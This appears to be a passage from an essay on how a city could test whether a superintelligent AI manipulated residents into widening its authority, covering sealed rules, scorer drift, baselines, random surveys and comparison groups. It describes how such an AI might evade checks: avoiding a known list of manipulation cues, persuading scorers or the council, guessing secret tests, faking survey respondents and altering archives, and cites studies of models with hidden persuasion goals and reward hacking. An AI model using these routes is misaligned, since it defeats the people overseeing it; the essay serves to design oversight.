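Psychologists have found similar differences. *Preregistration in practice* describes a comparison in which 44% of registered reports had positive results, against 96% of papers without a registered plan. In a registered report, reviewers approve the plan before the researchers collect data, and the journal agrees to publish whatever they find. The gaps were smaller in two other comparisons that also included studies with ordinary registered plans (64% against 79%, and 48% against 66%). Researchers may register riskier ideas, which could explain some of the difference. Still,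 a plan plausibly restrains people more when somebody else has examined it and the consequence no longer depends on the result.

Fewer positive results are an improvement only if some of the missing ones would have been wrong. Parapsychology is a useful case because most scientists doubt that its effects exist. Wiseman and Watt (2026) report in *Study preregistration* that an early form of registered report in that field also contained fewer significant results than ordinary articles.

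Writing a plan down doesn't ensure that anyone follows it. *Comparing dream to reality* (Claesen, Gomes and colleagues, 2021) compared 27 psychology studies with their registered plans. Two studies followed their plans in every respect checked, and one disclosed all its departures. The other 24 each had at least one departure that the article did not fully disclose, most often in the statistical analysis or the rules for excluding participants. Researchers can have good reasons to depart from a plan, and some departures are trivial. One team disclosed that it had planned to test 80 children and tested 81 by mistake. But all these articles carried a preregistration badge, and a reader who trusted the badge without opening the plan would have missed the undisclosed changes.

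Leading medical journals had begun to require trial registration by 2005, but *Registration of published randomized trials* estimates that researchers registered only about 65% of the trials that began enrolling after that year.

The city should therefore expect its scorers to depart from the document even if the AI doesn't manipulate them. It needs someone to compare what they did with what the document required. Claesen and colleagues could find the undisclosed departures only because the old plans still existed.

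### Reading the rule a year later

Suppose that in March the AI switches from separate conversations to one continuous conversation with each resident. Rule 2 forbids it to raise a fear that the resident confided in a different conversation. In August it reminds a woman of a fear she confided in April. One scorer calls this a hit because the rule was obviously about exploiting confidences. The other says it isn't a hit because there was only one conversation.

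Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) raises a general form of this problem, which is that almost any action accords with a rule on some interpretation. Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) gives an example. A person who has only ever added numbers below 57 calculates 68 + 57 as 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she had always meant "quus", an operation that matches addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. Her past answers fit both operations. If she appeals to a further rule, such as counting two heaps of marbles together, the sceptic can reinterpret "counting" in the same way. Adding an interpretation guide to the city's document would likewise give the scorers a second text to interpret.

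Wittgenstein thought that people can follow a rule without interpreting it because they have learned a shared practice. On Kripke's reading, people keep to the rule because others in their community would correct them. This is reassuring for arithmetic, but less so for a city where one AI has talked to everybody. If the AI has changed everyone's understanding of a rule in the same way, nobody is left to correct it.

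Claesen and colleagues had trouble interpreting study plans even with no AI involved. Study authors had changed terms between plan and article, such as "located in the US" in one and "US citizen" in the other. The two raters had to discuss their disagreements, and the team dropped two of its original eight questions because the raters interpreted them inconsistently.

The best reply is to make scoring mechanical where possible and to test the scorers where it isn't. In December, the city could have people mark 200 specimen conversations and seal their answers with the rules. A year later, the clerk mixes the unlabeled specimens in with the real conversations. If the first readers found 60 hits in the specimens and the new scorers find 35, the new scorers interpret the rule differently, and the city knows roughly by how much and in whose favor. The specimens can't settle a case that nobody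 imagined in December, such as the endless conversation. The city would need people the AI hasn't influenced to judge how the rule applies there.

### Avoiding the listed signs

When a rule is precise enough to score mechanically, an AI that knows the rule also knows exactly what to avoid. Wen and colleagues trained small programming models that learned to pass their evaluators' tests with programs that were still wrong. Similarly, an AI that knows rule 2 could keep its hits at zero and influence residents some other way.

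*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, indicates how much a list of signs might miss. The researchers ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, covering public policy, investments and dietary supplements. Participants gave an opinion, then either read one-sided information cards or talked with the model Gemini 3 Pro for at least five turns. They then gave their opinion again and had chances to act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus. The model always had a hidden goal of moving the participant toward one side. The researchers also told it to use manipulative tactics in one version, and not to deceive people or invent information in the other.

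An AI judge then searched the public-policy conversations for eight cues:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- maligning other people or groups
- making people doubt their surroundings
- making people doubt their own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

It found at least one cue in 30.3% of responses from the version told to use cues and in 8.8% of those from the other. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how often they changed people's opinions or got them to act. Both changed opinions more often than the cards did.

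If a city had allowed cues in at most 20% of responses, it would have rejected one version and approved the other, although the researchers detected no difference between their effects in the policy conversations. A difference may still have existed. On the other topics, the version told to manipulate sometimes had a larger effect. It strengthened more people's existing views about investments and made more people switch sides about supplements. But the researchers counted cues only in the policy conversations, so it is unknown whether cues caused these differences.

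People were less likely to move toward the model's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it made them doubt their surroundings or maligned others. These correlations are weak evidence, because Akbulut and colleagues did not correct for the number of comparisons and revised the results after finding an error in their data. The model may also have appealed to guilt mainly when someone was already resisting, which would make guilt look less effective than it was.

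A count of cues therefore seems a poor measure of influence. It can still be a useful measure of conduct, because an AI that frightens residents with invented emergencies is trying to break the agreement whether or not it succeeds. A low count is harder to interpret. The version with few cues may have been arguing well, or it may have been manipulating people in ways not on the list, and neither the study nor the city's list could distinguish the two.

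This limits how much a clean result should lower the city's suspicion. Suppose, as before, that the city starts with a 30% suspicion of manipulation. If every manipulative AI would use the listed tactics in 3% of conversations, a clean result lowers the suspicion to about 1%. If half of manipulative AIs would avoid the list entirely, it falls only to 18%, and if nine in ten would, to 28%. If the city still wants the chance of manipulation to be below about 9%, it should act on a clean result only if it thinks that at most about one in five manipulators would avoid the list, which is a strong assumption to make about a superintelligence that has read the rules.

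The natural reply is to keep the rules secret. Suppose residents can think of 20 tactics, and the sealed document covers 5 of them. An AI that doesn't know which 5 are covered has a 75% chance of avoiding them if it uses one tactic, but only a 28% chance if it uses four. So secrecy works best against an AI that needs a wide range of methods. An honest AI can't check that it is complying with a hidden rule, but this seems a minor objection when it has agreed not to manipulate anyone by any method.

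But the list may not stay secret. The people who wrote it live in the city and talk to the AI all year, and a superintelligence might guess what they wrote. Opening the list also reveals it. If the city then writes a new test for the second year, the people writing it will already have spent a year with the AI. The city would do better to write ten years of tests in the first December and open one envelope each year, though the later tests will be increasingly out of date.

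### Changing the rule

In October, the river floods. The AI asks residents to give it control of the pumps immediately, and reminds people living near the river of what they told it about their fear of drowning. Everything it says is true, and most residents are grateful. The scorers find 40 hits, because the people who wrote rule 2 never considered that using a private fear might save someone's life. Under rule 4, the proposal to widen the AI's authority lapses when the case for it is strongest.

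The city could let the scorers excuse emergencies, but then people who had spent a year with the AI would decide what counts as an emergency. The AI could also let a small problem grow to trigger the exception. Delayed amendment is a better compromise. Residents may change the rule whenever they like, but the change applies only to conversations at least a year later. The effect of a single persuasive conversation tends to fade over the following months, so the delay gives residents time to reconsider. It helps much less if the AI keeps talking to them throughout. The delay also leaves the city with a rule it knows is bad for another year.

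A delay doesn't help if the people bound by the rule can also abolish the delay. Commitments can be dropped for quite ordinary reasons, as happened with Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy, published in 2023, set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and the safeguards that each required. The company committed to pause development if it couldn't put the safeguards in place in time, but it removed that commitment in February 2026.

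In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund describe two reasons the company gave for changing its policy. If Anthropic stopped while competitors continued, less careful developers might take the lead. The old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very costly measures or a pause. Nobody attributes the change to manipulation by an AI. Williams and Freund largely agree with the company's reasons, and think dropping a commitment is more honest than keeping one the company wouldn't follow.

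The old policy was also weaker than many people had believed. A footnote already allowed Anthropic to relax its safeguards if competitors lacked similar ones. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company could always revise the policy, but that it was easy to get the impression it was "binding ourselves to the mast". A critic replied in the comments that a pause had always depended on whether Anthropic's leaders thought it was a good idea, since otherwise they would change the policy. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people had relied on the old promises, and that breaking them makes later ones harder to trust.

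A developer can still stop without a rule requiring it. In November 2026, Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, as Beatrice Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said no safety incident had prompted the delay. But such restraint depends on the leaders' judgment at the time, and the city wants protection in case the AI has changed its own leaders' judgment. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei also calls for legislation on the pace of AI development. A company can't repeal a law by itself, and the city could similarly require a neighboring city's consent before anyone changes its criterion.

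Amendments should at least leave a record. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) keeps the wording and date of safety goals that the company has completed or significantly changed. An archive like this would let the city's residents see that someone had softened a rule, though by then they might approve of the change.

### Which self should decide

Residents could object to the whole arrangement. After a year with the AI, they know far more about it than they did last December, so they may see no reason to follow criteria they set before they had used it.

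*Parfit and the Russians* discusses a case from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A young Russian nobleman with socialist ideals will inherit vast estates in several years. He means to give the land to the peasants but knows that his ideals may fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise not to consent, even if he asks her to. In Futility Closet's *Persons and Promises* (2016), his ideals do fade, and he asks her to revoke the document. She believes that the man she made her promise to no longer exists, so the man in front of her can't release her from it.

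Parfit's view of personal identity partly supports her. In an earlier paper (1973), he describes how direct connections, such as memories, intentions and lasting traits, link a person's earlier and later selves. These connections vary in strength, and if they are weak enough, the older nobleman may lack the standing to cancel a promise made to the younger one.

But weak connections also count against the young man. If the later owner is almost a different person, it is unclear why the young man should be able to give away that owner's land. Parfit accepts that past commitments may bind a person less as the connections weaken. *How should we treat our future selves?* defends a future self's "right to an open present", a claim to live by the principles it holds at that time.

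How the nobleman changed his mind seems important. If he had studied the estate and found that the peasants would lose the land to moneylenders within a year, his younger self would presumably have wanted to know. If a land agent on commission had flattered him every evening until he gave up his ideals, the younger self would have the better claim. The city can't use this distinction directly, though, because it would have to find out whether the AI had manipulated residents before it could decide whether to apply its test for manipulation.

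Psychiatric advance directives avoid this circle by naming the signs of an episode beforehand. A woman with bipolar disorder might write, while she is well, that doctors should admit her to a hospital if she stops sleeping and starts giving away her savings, even if she refuses at the time. Laws differ on whether doctors can override such a refusal. The case for following her directive is that she has been through earlier episodes and knows what they do to her judgment. Doctors, who are not ill themselves, can confirm the signs, and in a few weeks she will probably be well enough to say whether they did the right thing. But doctors can misread the signs, and she may have a good reason for refusing even during an episode.

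Unlike the patient, the city has no earlier episode to learn from. The people who would check its residents for manipulation may be manipulated themselves, and nobody knows when anyone will recover. The city can still copy the directive's modest scope. If a December rule that blocks one proposal for two years turns out to be wrong, later residents lose little, because they can widen the AI's authority when the rule expires. A rule that barred the AI from power forever would need a much stronger defense. The earlier self therefore has its best claim when it foresaw the change, named the signs and asked for something the later self can give up without much harm.

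### A verdict that nobody acts on

Suppose the rule is still in force at the end of the year, and the scorers read it as intended and find 34 hits. Nobody disputes the count, but the city council votes to widen the AI's authority anyway.

The AI could have produced this result without influencing the scorers, just by persuading a majority of the council that the tactics did no harm, that the people who wrote the rules were afraid of something they didn't understand, or that a two-year delay would lead to deaths. Some of these claims could be true. But a sound verdict doesn't help the city if the AI has persuaded the council to ignore it.

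Improving the test then barely helps. If the test catches 97% of manipulative AIs but the council acts on only 30% of alarms, the city stops 29% of them. A perfect test would raise this only to 30%, while acting on 60% of alarms with the existing test would raise it to 58%.

Rule 4 tries to solve this by making the consequence automatic, so that nobody has to vote for it. It works best if nobody has to act at all. If a clerk has to cancel the AI's new powers after an alarm, a sympathetic clerk can put it off. The same delay leaves the AI with less authority if the powers expire on December 31 and only a clean verdict renews them. The city's initial suspicion is also well above the level at which it could safely widen the AI's authority, so it should refuse unless a verdict lowers that suspicion enough. A late, missing or disputed verdict would then count as a refusal. The AI also must not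 run the computers that enforce the expiry date.

Automatic consequences can bias the steps that lead to them, as Anthropic's second reason for changing its policy suggests. A scorer who has counted 20 hits and knows that one more will block a popular proposal may judge the next case too leniently. The city can reduce this pressure by giving each scorer only part of the sample and hiding the running total from all of them. A mild consequence also helps. Blocking new authority is much easier to accept than shutting down the ambulances, and a scorer who fears that recording a hit will lead to deaths has an understandable reason not to record it.

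Even so, the council could pass a new law the next morning. An automatic consequence can't stop people who have the power to undo it, but it forces them to override the verdict openly, under their own names, instead of ignoring it. Residents who still object then have something definite to oppose, and a required delay gives them time to do it. Ulysses went further and told his sailors to tie him tighter if he begged them to let him go. The city could copy him by doubling the delay whenever someone proposes repeal soon after an alarm, although this would delay a justified repeal as much as an unjustified one. And the sailors could follow his orders only because the wax in their ears kept them from hearing the Sirens. If the AI has also persuaded the neighboring city and most of the voters, they can wait out the delay, repeal the rule and legally widen the AI's authority.

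## Records and measurements from outside the AI's influence

An outside reference point is a record, measurement or random draw whose content, selection and storage the suspect AI could not have affected. The city's December rule is useful because the people who wrote it had not yet talked to the AI. Old surveys, rainfall figures and dice throws can have a similar advantage.

Suppose that before the AI started work, residents wrote 5,000 letters describing what they wanted from it. The AI can't have affected what they wrote. But if the panel has time to read only twenty and uses the AI's search tool to pick them, the AI can choose the twenty most favorable to it. It could also change the text if somebody scanned the letters onto a computer that the AI runs and threw away the paper.

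| Candidate | Content | Selection | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| December letters in a sealed box | Out of reach | Out of reach if people read them all or draw some by lot | Out of reach while people guard the box |
| Old newspaper articles online | Out of reach if they predate AI | Within reach if the AI does the searching | Depends on who runs the archive |
| Ambulance times in the AI's logs | Within reach, because the AI runs the ambulances | Within reach if the AI picks the months | Within reach |
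| This year's opinion survey | Within reach, because the AI has talked to the respondents | Out of reach if people draw addresses by lot | Out of reach on guarded paper |
| Dice thrown in public | Out of reach | Out of reach if people agreed beforehand which throw counts | Out of reach if many witnesses write it down |

This year's survey fails on content, but the city still needs it because measuring change requires comparing an old survey with a new one.

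### Records from before the AI

In December, each resident could write down their position on AI authority, their reasons for it and what would change their mind. A year later, nobody would have to rely on the memory of a converted resident who believes they always agreed. The record of what would change their mind may be the most useful part. Suppose a woman wrote that she would support wider authority if ambulances reached her street within eight minutes. If they now do, she has a good explanation for her conversion. If they take twelve minutes and she changed her mind anyway, the panel should interview her, though she may just have heard a good argument she hadn't foreseen.

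Old surveys cover more people in less depth. Recordings and texts from before language models come from people who did not know that anyone would use their words as a baseline. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues used podcasts in this way in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024), and later extended the study to episodes up to April 2026. Early versions of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, used words such as "delve", "boast" and "meticulous" far more than people did. Finding those words in essays would show little about the writers, who may have pasted them in. The researchers therefore kept only podcasts that sounded unscripted, which left 824,634 episodes and about 737,000 hours of talk.

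Words go in and out of fashion anyway, so a simple before-and-after comparison would not be enough. For each word, the researchers built a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of words that ChatGPT doesn't favor. They chose the weights so that the mix had risen and fallen with the word before ChatGPT's release, then used the mix to estimate how common the word would have been without ChatGPT. In science and technology podcasts, "delve" was about 44% more common than its control 13 to 18 months after the release (95% confidence interval 22% to 63%). The figure was just over 30% for education and business podcasts and 9% for a sample of all categories, while in sports podcasts the word was slightly less common than expected. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favored most, 28 became more common relative to their controls, 13 of them clearly so. The effect disappeared when the researchers repeated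 the test with 28 earlier dates in place of the real release date.

Use of "delve" later fell to 15% below its control in science and technology and 35% below in the sample of all categories. By then people had begun to treat the word as a sign of AI writing, and newer models used it less. If speakers were avoiding the word because it was associated with AI, then AI was still influencing them. A measure's return to its old level therefore doesn't show that the influence has ended.

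A change in the measuring instrument can also look like a change in people. Yakura and colleagues noticed that "um" suddenly became more common in YouTube's transcripts around May 2020, probably because YouTube had changed its transcription software, so they transcribed every recording again with one program. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) examined 44 years of papers from a conference on human-computer interaction. The share of four-word phrases that appeared in more than one paper rose from an average of 0.39% in 2009–2020 to 0.45% in 2025. The rise began in 2021, before authors could have used AI tools that might make prose more uniform, and the share was back at 0.39% in 2026. At one stage the measure also picked up the publisher's production practices. *Asymmetric Discourse Homogenization on Reddit Was a Text-Length Artifact* (2026) withdrew an earlier finding that discussions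 on Reddit had become more alike after ChatGPT, because differences in comment length had produced it.

Even a real change can have several causes. *The em-dash em-beds in Congress* (2026) analyzed nearly 150,000 press releases from members of the US Congress and found that em-dashes became much more common in 2025. AI writing tools were spreading at the time, but a new Congress and a new administration also took office that January. Em-dashes nearly doubled in both parties, even in offices that kept the same member. This makes turnover among members a less likely explanation but doesn't rule out new staff.

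Opinion is harder to track than vocabulary, and there seems to be no long-run study of it comparable to the podcast study. Most of the evidence comes from short experiments. *Reactive Writers* (2026) summarizes earlier work in which biased writing assistants changed both the opinions people expressed and the attitudes they held afterwards, often without their noticing. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports randomized trials in which AI help with writing affected the views and judgments people expressed. These results make a slow drift in opinion plausible, but they don't show how large it would be after a year.

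The city also needs dated records of what the AI told people. Carnegie Endowment (2026) points out that scholars studying how a chatbot's answers affected an election can't collect those answers afterwards, and it recommends asking chatbots the same questions every day or week and saving the answers. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) did this for 30 days with models including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. On five days in September, Opus became more neutral about presidents. The share of actions it rated as having no material long-run effect rose from at most 2.5% to 8% at one setting and 14% at another. Anthropic had published no change to the model's instructions, and the model gave the same answer as before when asked for its knowledge cutoff, so probably nobody would have noticed the shift without the daily record.

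### What could explain the 17 points

A comparison with last year can show the city that opinion moved, but not that anyone manipulated it. If the figures of 45% and 62% both come from random samples of 1,000 residents, the margin of error on the difference is about four points, so chance doesn't explain the rise. Several other things could:

- The ambulances got faster, and people noticed.
- Residents learned more about what the AI does.
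- A flood or a scandal at city hall changed what they wanted from government.
- Newspapers, politicians or other AIs persuaded them.
- Some opponents moved away and supporters moved in.
- The surveyors changed the wording, or switched from doorsteps to websites.
- Some of the respondents were not residents, or not people.

Some of these are easy to check. If newcomers make up 15% of the city and 70% of them support wider authority, while everyone else still splits 45 to 55, overall support is about 49%. Newcomers then account for about four of the 17 points. The city can remove this effect by surveying the same people twice. Newcomers can matter a lot in some places. On AskConservatives, one of the Reddit forums in the reanalysis, people who first commented after December 2022 wrote 73% of the later comments in both groups studied.

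Learning is harder to separate from manipulation because both happen in conversation. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) found in British trials that people learned roughly as much about politics from talking to an AI as from searching the internet. If the city's residents learned this way, some probably changed their minds for good reasons.

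One way to judge a shift in opinion is to compare it with the shift a fair discussion would have produced. In a deliberative poll, organizers give a random sample of citizens balanced briefings, let them talk in small groups and question opposing experts, and survey them before and after. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) compares the effects of chatbot conversations with the results of four American deliberative polls from 2019 to 2023, covering 65 proposals. The study recruited 4,088 people and assigned most of them to discuss the same proposals with one of six chatbots, and the rest to talk to a chatbot about travel. On average, opinions tended to move in the same direction as in the polls after conversations about the proposals, while the travel conversations showed no such pattern.

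The match was only partial, because deliberation had brought people's opinions closer together, while the chatbot conversations pushed them slightly further apart, although the difference from the travel group was not statistically significant. Hewitt and colleagues also warn that a chatbot could produce the same result as deliberation through a quite different process. About half of the proposals came from a 2023 poll about chatbots, held after ChatGPT's release, so that part of the baseline may not be free of AI influence.

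The city could hold its own deliberative poll in December. If support rose from 45% to 52% during the poll, careful discussion might account for seven of the 17 points. The other ten would still need explaining, but the panel couldn't assume manipulation caused them, because residents would have had a year's experience of the AI's work since December.

### Predictions that turn out right or wrong

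Some facts don't depend on anyone's opinion. Suppose an AI tells a city's residents in March that controlling the traffic lights would let it cut the average ambulance journey from eleven minutes to nine by September. The city tries it, and volunteers time the journeys with stopwatches. Even if the AI has persuaded the whole city that it is brilliant, that won't shorten the times they record.

A pattern of errors would be more informative than a single one. Suppose nine of the AI's ten forecasts about its own performance were too optimistic. If errors were independent and equally likely in either direction, the chance of at least nine being too optimistic would be about 1%. The AI might still be honestly overconfident, or one hard winter might have made several forecasts wrong. But residents relied on those forecasts when they made up their minds, so the panel would have good reason to examine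 how the AI made them.

The AI can interfere with this test too. It runs the ambulances, so it could meet its target by taking drivers from the fire service. If it chooses what to forecast, it can stick to easy questions, so people should choose the questions. Rainfall and foreign elections are harder for the AI to influence, but a good record of forecasting rainfall is little evidence that it is honest about its own powers.

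Some of the most persuasive forecasts are never tested. If the AI warns that forty people will die next year unless the city gives it more authority, and the city agrees, nobody finds out what would have happened otherwise. The panel could still check other things that should be true if the warning is right. For instance, last year's hospital records should show a similar number of deaths that the new powers would have prevented. Even a perfect forecasting record wouldn't rule out manipulation, because the AI could frighten people with accurate forecasts chosen for their effect.

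### Random draws

Random assignment can reveal influence that no participant reports, as the coin tosses did in the trial of fifty analysts. Yakura and colleagues also used it in an experiment where 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot secretly instructed to use one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". Players used a given word in 61% of cases when the chatbot had used it and in 17% when it had used the alternative. After three minutes of unrelated tasks, they described new pictures with no chatbot present, and the figures were still 58% and 23%. Only 15 of the 496 noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary. Because chance decided which word each player heard, players' own habits can't explain the gap.

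The city can survey residents at randomly assigned times that the AI never sees. Suppose the AI calls every resident once a month. Officials pick 8,000 residents at random and send someone to ask half of them for their opinion the day before the call and the other half the day after. If 55% of the first group support wider authority and 59% of the second do, the calls have probably raised support, at least briefly. A gap of four points or more would arise by chance less than once in a thousand such surveys. The comparison can reveal this effect even if every resident sincerely denies it.

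If the AI learned who was due for a visit after the call, it could behave better with them. Officials should therefore choose whom to visit by throwing dice, instead of using a computer that the AI might read or predict. They should also announce beforehand which throw will count, so that an official who dislikes the result can't replace it with another throw. Conversations should be chosen for inspection after they have ended, when the AI can no longer change how it behaved in them.

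A random draw can reveal only influence that differs between the groups it creates. Both halves of the sample have lived with the AI for the same year, so the four-point gap leaves out any influence that built up slowly in both. Measuring that would require a comparison with people the AI had not reached. The gap also doesn't show whether the calls contained good arguments or tricks.

### Who is answering the survey

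Most of these comparisons need a new survey, and an AI that can't change residents' minds might answer the survey for them. For *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an AI agent that takes online surveys while posing as a person. It has an age, income and home state, remembers its earlier answers, moves the mouse like a human and makes typing mistakes. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks, questions meant to catch bots and careless people. When asked to type 17 if it was human or the first digits of pi if it was an AI, it always typed 17. Westwood also calculated that 10 to 52 such respondents could have changed which candidate led in each of seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign. The polls averaged about 1,600 respondents.

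The 99.8% is the pass rate on individual questions, not the share of fake respondents who would get through a real survey company's defenses. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that Westwood gave the agent a survey to complete but never showed that it could join a panel of respondents, build a credible history and evade the company's checks on devices and accounts. They also complain that he withheld his code. *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which had published Westwood's paper, rejected their reply. One author works for the survey company Prolific and another used to advise it.

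Estimates of actual contamination vary widely. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) describes a study funded by Prolific. The study flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from twelve companies as probably not human, but about 16% of 400 responses from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Westwood told Retraction Watch that nobody outside Prolific could verify these figures because the company hadn't released its detector.

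Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, first tried their tests on 211 people in person to learn how often real humans failed. Only 2.4% failed at least one of the five best tests. On seven online platforms, the failure rate ranged from 6% (Prolific) to 41% (Mechanical Turk), though some of those who failed may have been people pasting in text or looking up answers. Mechanical Turk respondents also seemed much more accepting of using AI to fill in surveys than the people tested in person, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers removed the responses that had failed.

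Six agents designed without knowledge of the tests failed them every time, but one whose designer knew all the tests was never caught. Zhang and colleagues doubt that many such agents are in use, because this one cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1. That is reassuring about people who fake surveys for money, but much less so about an AI that wants authority over a city and may know which tests the city uses.

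Fake supporters would have to make up about 31% of all responses to produce the whole rise from 45% to 62% without anyone changing their mind. That would be possible on the worst platform in Zhang's study, but it is well above the failure rates on the others. A small fraud could still matter in a close contest, since fake supporters would need to make up only about 4% of responses to raise apparent support from 49% to 51%. The city can avoid most of the danger by choosing addresses at random and sending people to knock on doors. Westwood thinks surveys based on random addresses are probably immune.

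A real resident can also let an AI write the answers. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) reports that one laboratory repeatedly saw signs of AI in up to 45% of submissions, including one remark about not experiencing confusion "in the same way humans do". An interviewer at the door would prevent this too, but a year of conversations with the AI may still have changed the resident's opinions.

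### Altered archives and time stamps

Old records can be altered after they are stored. In February 2026, Wikipedia editors learned that the operator of archive.today, a site that keeps copies of web pages, had altered some of the copies during a feud with a blogger. Mitchsavl (2026), in *English Wikipedia deprecates archive.today after DDoS against blog, altered content*, reports that the operator had replaced an alias of their own with the blogger's name. The English Wikipedia had almost 700,000 links to the site, and its editors decided within two days to remove them, though one objected that this was the only known case of tampering. Once an operator has changed some pages, readers have little reason to trust the rest without another copy to compare them with.

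Other records will never be archived. Lozo (2026) reports in *News outlets like NYT and USA Today are blocking the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine* that 23 news organizations block the Wayback Machine, the best-known archive of web pages, because they don't want AI companies to train models on the saved copies. Historians studying the 2020s may have to rely on whatever the publishers keep.

Cryptographic time-stamping protects against some of this. For each December statement, the city computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text, and prints it in newspapers across the country. Anyone with a copy of the statement can later recompute the code and compare it with the printed one. If the codes match, the text almost certainly existed when the newspaper came out and has not changed since. To fool this check, the AI would have to collect and replace thousands of old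 newspapers or find a different text with the same code. No known method can find such a text, but nobody can be sure that a superintelligence could not.

A matching code doesn't show who wrote the statement, whether it was true or sincere, or whether its author was free of influence at the time. Nobody can recover a lost statement from its code, so the city still needs several copies on paper. If a statement is only "yes" or "no", the AI can compute the code for each and see which one matches, so the city should add a long string of random characters to every statement before computing its code. If officials stamp 5,000 statements but show the panel only the 200 they like, all 200 codes will still match. Each resident should therefore keep a copy of their statement and check that the city has included it.

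The AI could also leave every statement intact and influence how people read them. Five thousand statements would take weeks to read, and an AI could summarize them in seconds. PsyPost describes an experiment in which people read about obscure historical events either on Wikipedia or in summaries by GPT-4o, some of which the researchers had told the model to slant liberal or conservative. The summaries were all factually accurate and differed only in framing, tone and emphasis. Even so, relying on a chatbot for history could influence readers' political views. A summary of the December statements could similarly mention every objection to AI authority and make them all sound quaint. The panel would do better to read 400 statements drawn by lot, enough to estimate how common an objection was to within about five percentage points.

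### An aging baseline

A baseline becomes less useful over time even if nobody tampers with it. If 6% of the residents who wrote statements die or move away each year, only about 54% will remain after ten years. The questions also become outdated. In the first December, residents could say whether an AI should send out ambulances. Ten years later, many of them may not remember a human dispatcher, and people may instead be debating whether the AI should decide which hospitals to close.

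Yakura and colleagues use comparison words to extend their baseline to later years. This works only while ChatGPT has little effect on those words, and they acknowledge that it may affect them too. They conclude that human language can no longer serve as an independent reference point, because people now learn some of it from machines. Later researchers can still use recordings from before 2022, but only those that already exist.

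The city could write new questions each December and use the answers as the next baseline. But residents would write and answer them after living with the AI, so each new baseline would include any influence the AI had already had. Suppose the AI moves opinion by three points a year. Each survey would be within the margin of error of the one before, and officials who compared only neighboring years might never notice the change, even after it reached 30 points over ten years. They could detect it by repeating some of the original questions every year alongside the new ones. That works only for questions that still mean the same thing to residents, and the residents deciding which ones do would have spent ten years talking to the AI.

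## Human populations kept apart from AI

Records of opinion become outdated, and new ones may already reflect the AI's influence. A city could try to avoid both problems by keeping some residents away from the AI. Officials could ask these residents new questions every year to learn what people think without the AI's influence.

The city could measure these people's opinions as a comparison group or ask them to judge the AI's campaign. Members of a comparison group don't need to be wise or even know about the dispute, but the city needs many of them, and they have to resemble other residents in everything except contact with the AI. If a little of its influence reaches them, the measurement is less accurate but still has some value. Twelve judges may be enough, and they don't have to be typical, but they must understand the campaign, and one persuasive briefing could compromise them all.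 The same people can't easily do both jobs, because judges have to study what the AI told residents, and after that they are no longer free of its influence.

### Why a comparison group is needed

Suppose the AI talks with every resident for an hour a day, and the panel compares residents who changed their minds with those who didn't. The panel might find that the converts were lonelier and more anxious, which would show who was easy to persuade. But because both groups had spent the same time with the AI, the panel could wrongly conclude that loneliness and anxiety caused the rise in support.

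Geoffrey Rose (1985), in *Sick individuals and sick populations*, describes this problem in medicine. If everyone smoked 20 cigarettes a day, researchers who compared sick people with healthy ones would conclude that lung cancer was a genetic disease, since only susceptibility would determine who got it. In a real example Rose gives, researchers found no relation within Scotland, where everyone's water is soft, between the softness of a town's water and its death rate from heart and circulatory disease. When they included the rest of the UK, where the water varies much more, they found a strong relation.

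Rose distinguishes between asking why one person gets a disease and asking why a population has so much of it. Blood pressure varied among the men in both groups, Kenyan nomads and London civil servants, perhaps for much the same reasons. But it was higher across the whole London group, and researchers could not have found out why by studying only Londoners.

A cause can even be responsible for nearly all cases of a disease while barely predicting who gets it. *Economic and social determinants of disease* (Marmot, 2001) describes a study of British civil servants in which 95% of lung cancer deaths were among smokers. Age, smoking and employment level together still explained only 7% of the individual variation in lung cancer deaths, because most smokers don't die of the disease. In the city, the AI could similarly be responsible for almost every conversion even if the time residents spent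 with it barely predicted who converted.

Comparing whole populations risks what Marmot calls the ecological fallacy. A country with more smokers may have more lung cancer, but that alone doesn't show that the smokers are the ones getting it. Similarly, if support rises faster in neighborhoods that have the AI, some of the converts may never have used it but heard its arguments from a neighbor. The comparison can show how much the AI's presence changed opinion overall, but not which residents it influenced.

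### Dividing up the 17 points

Before the AI starts work, the city randomly selects some residents whom the AI will never talk to. At that point, support for giving the AI wider authority is 45% in both groups. A year later, it is 62% among exposed residents and 50% among separated ones. The separated group's 5-point rise reflects events that affected everyone, such as a flood or a scandal at city hall. The remaining 12 points of the exposed group's 17-point rise are attributed to exposure to the AI.

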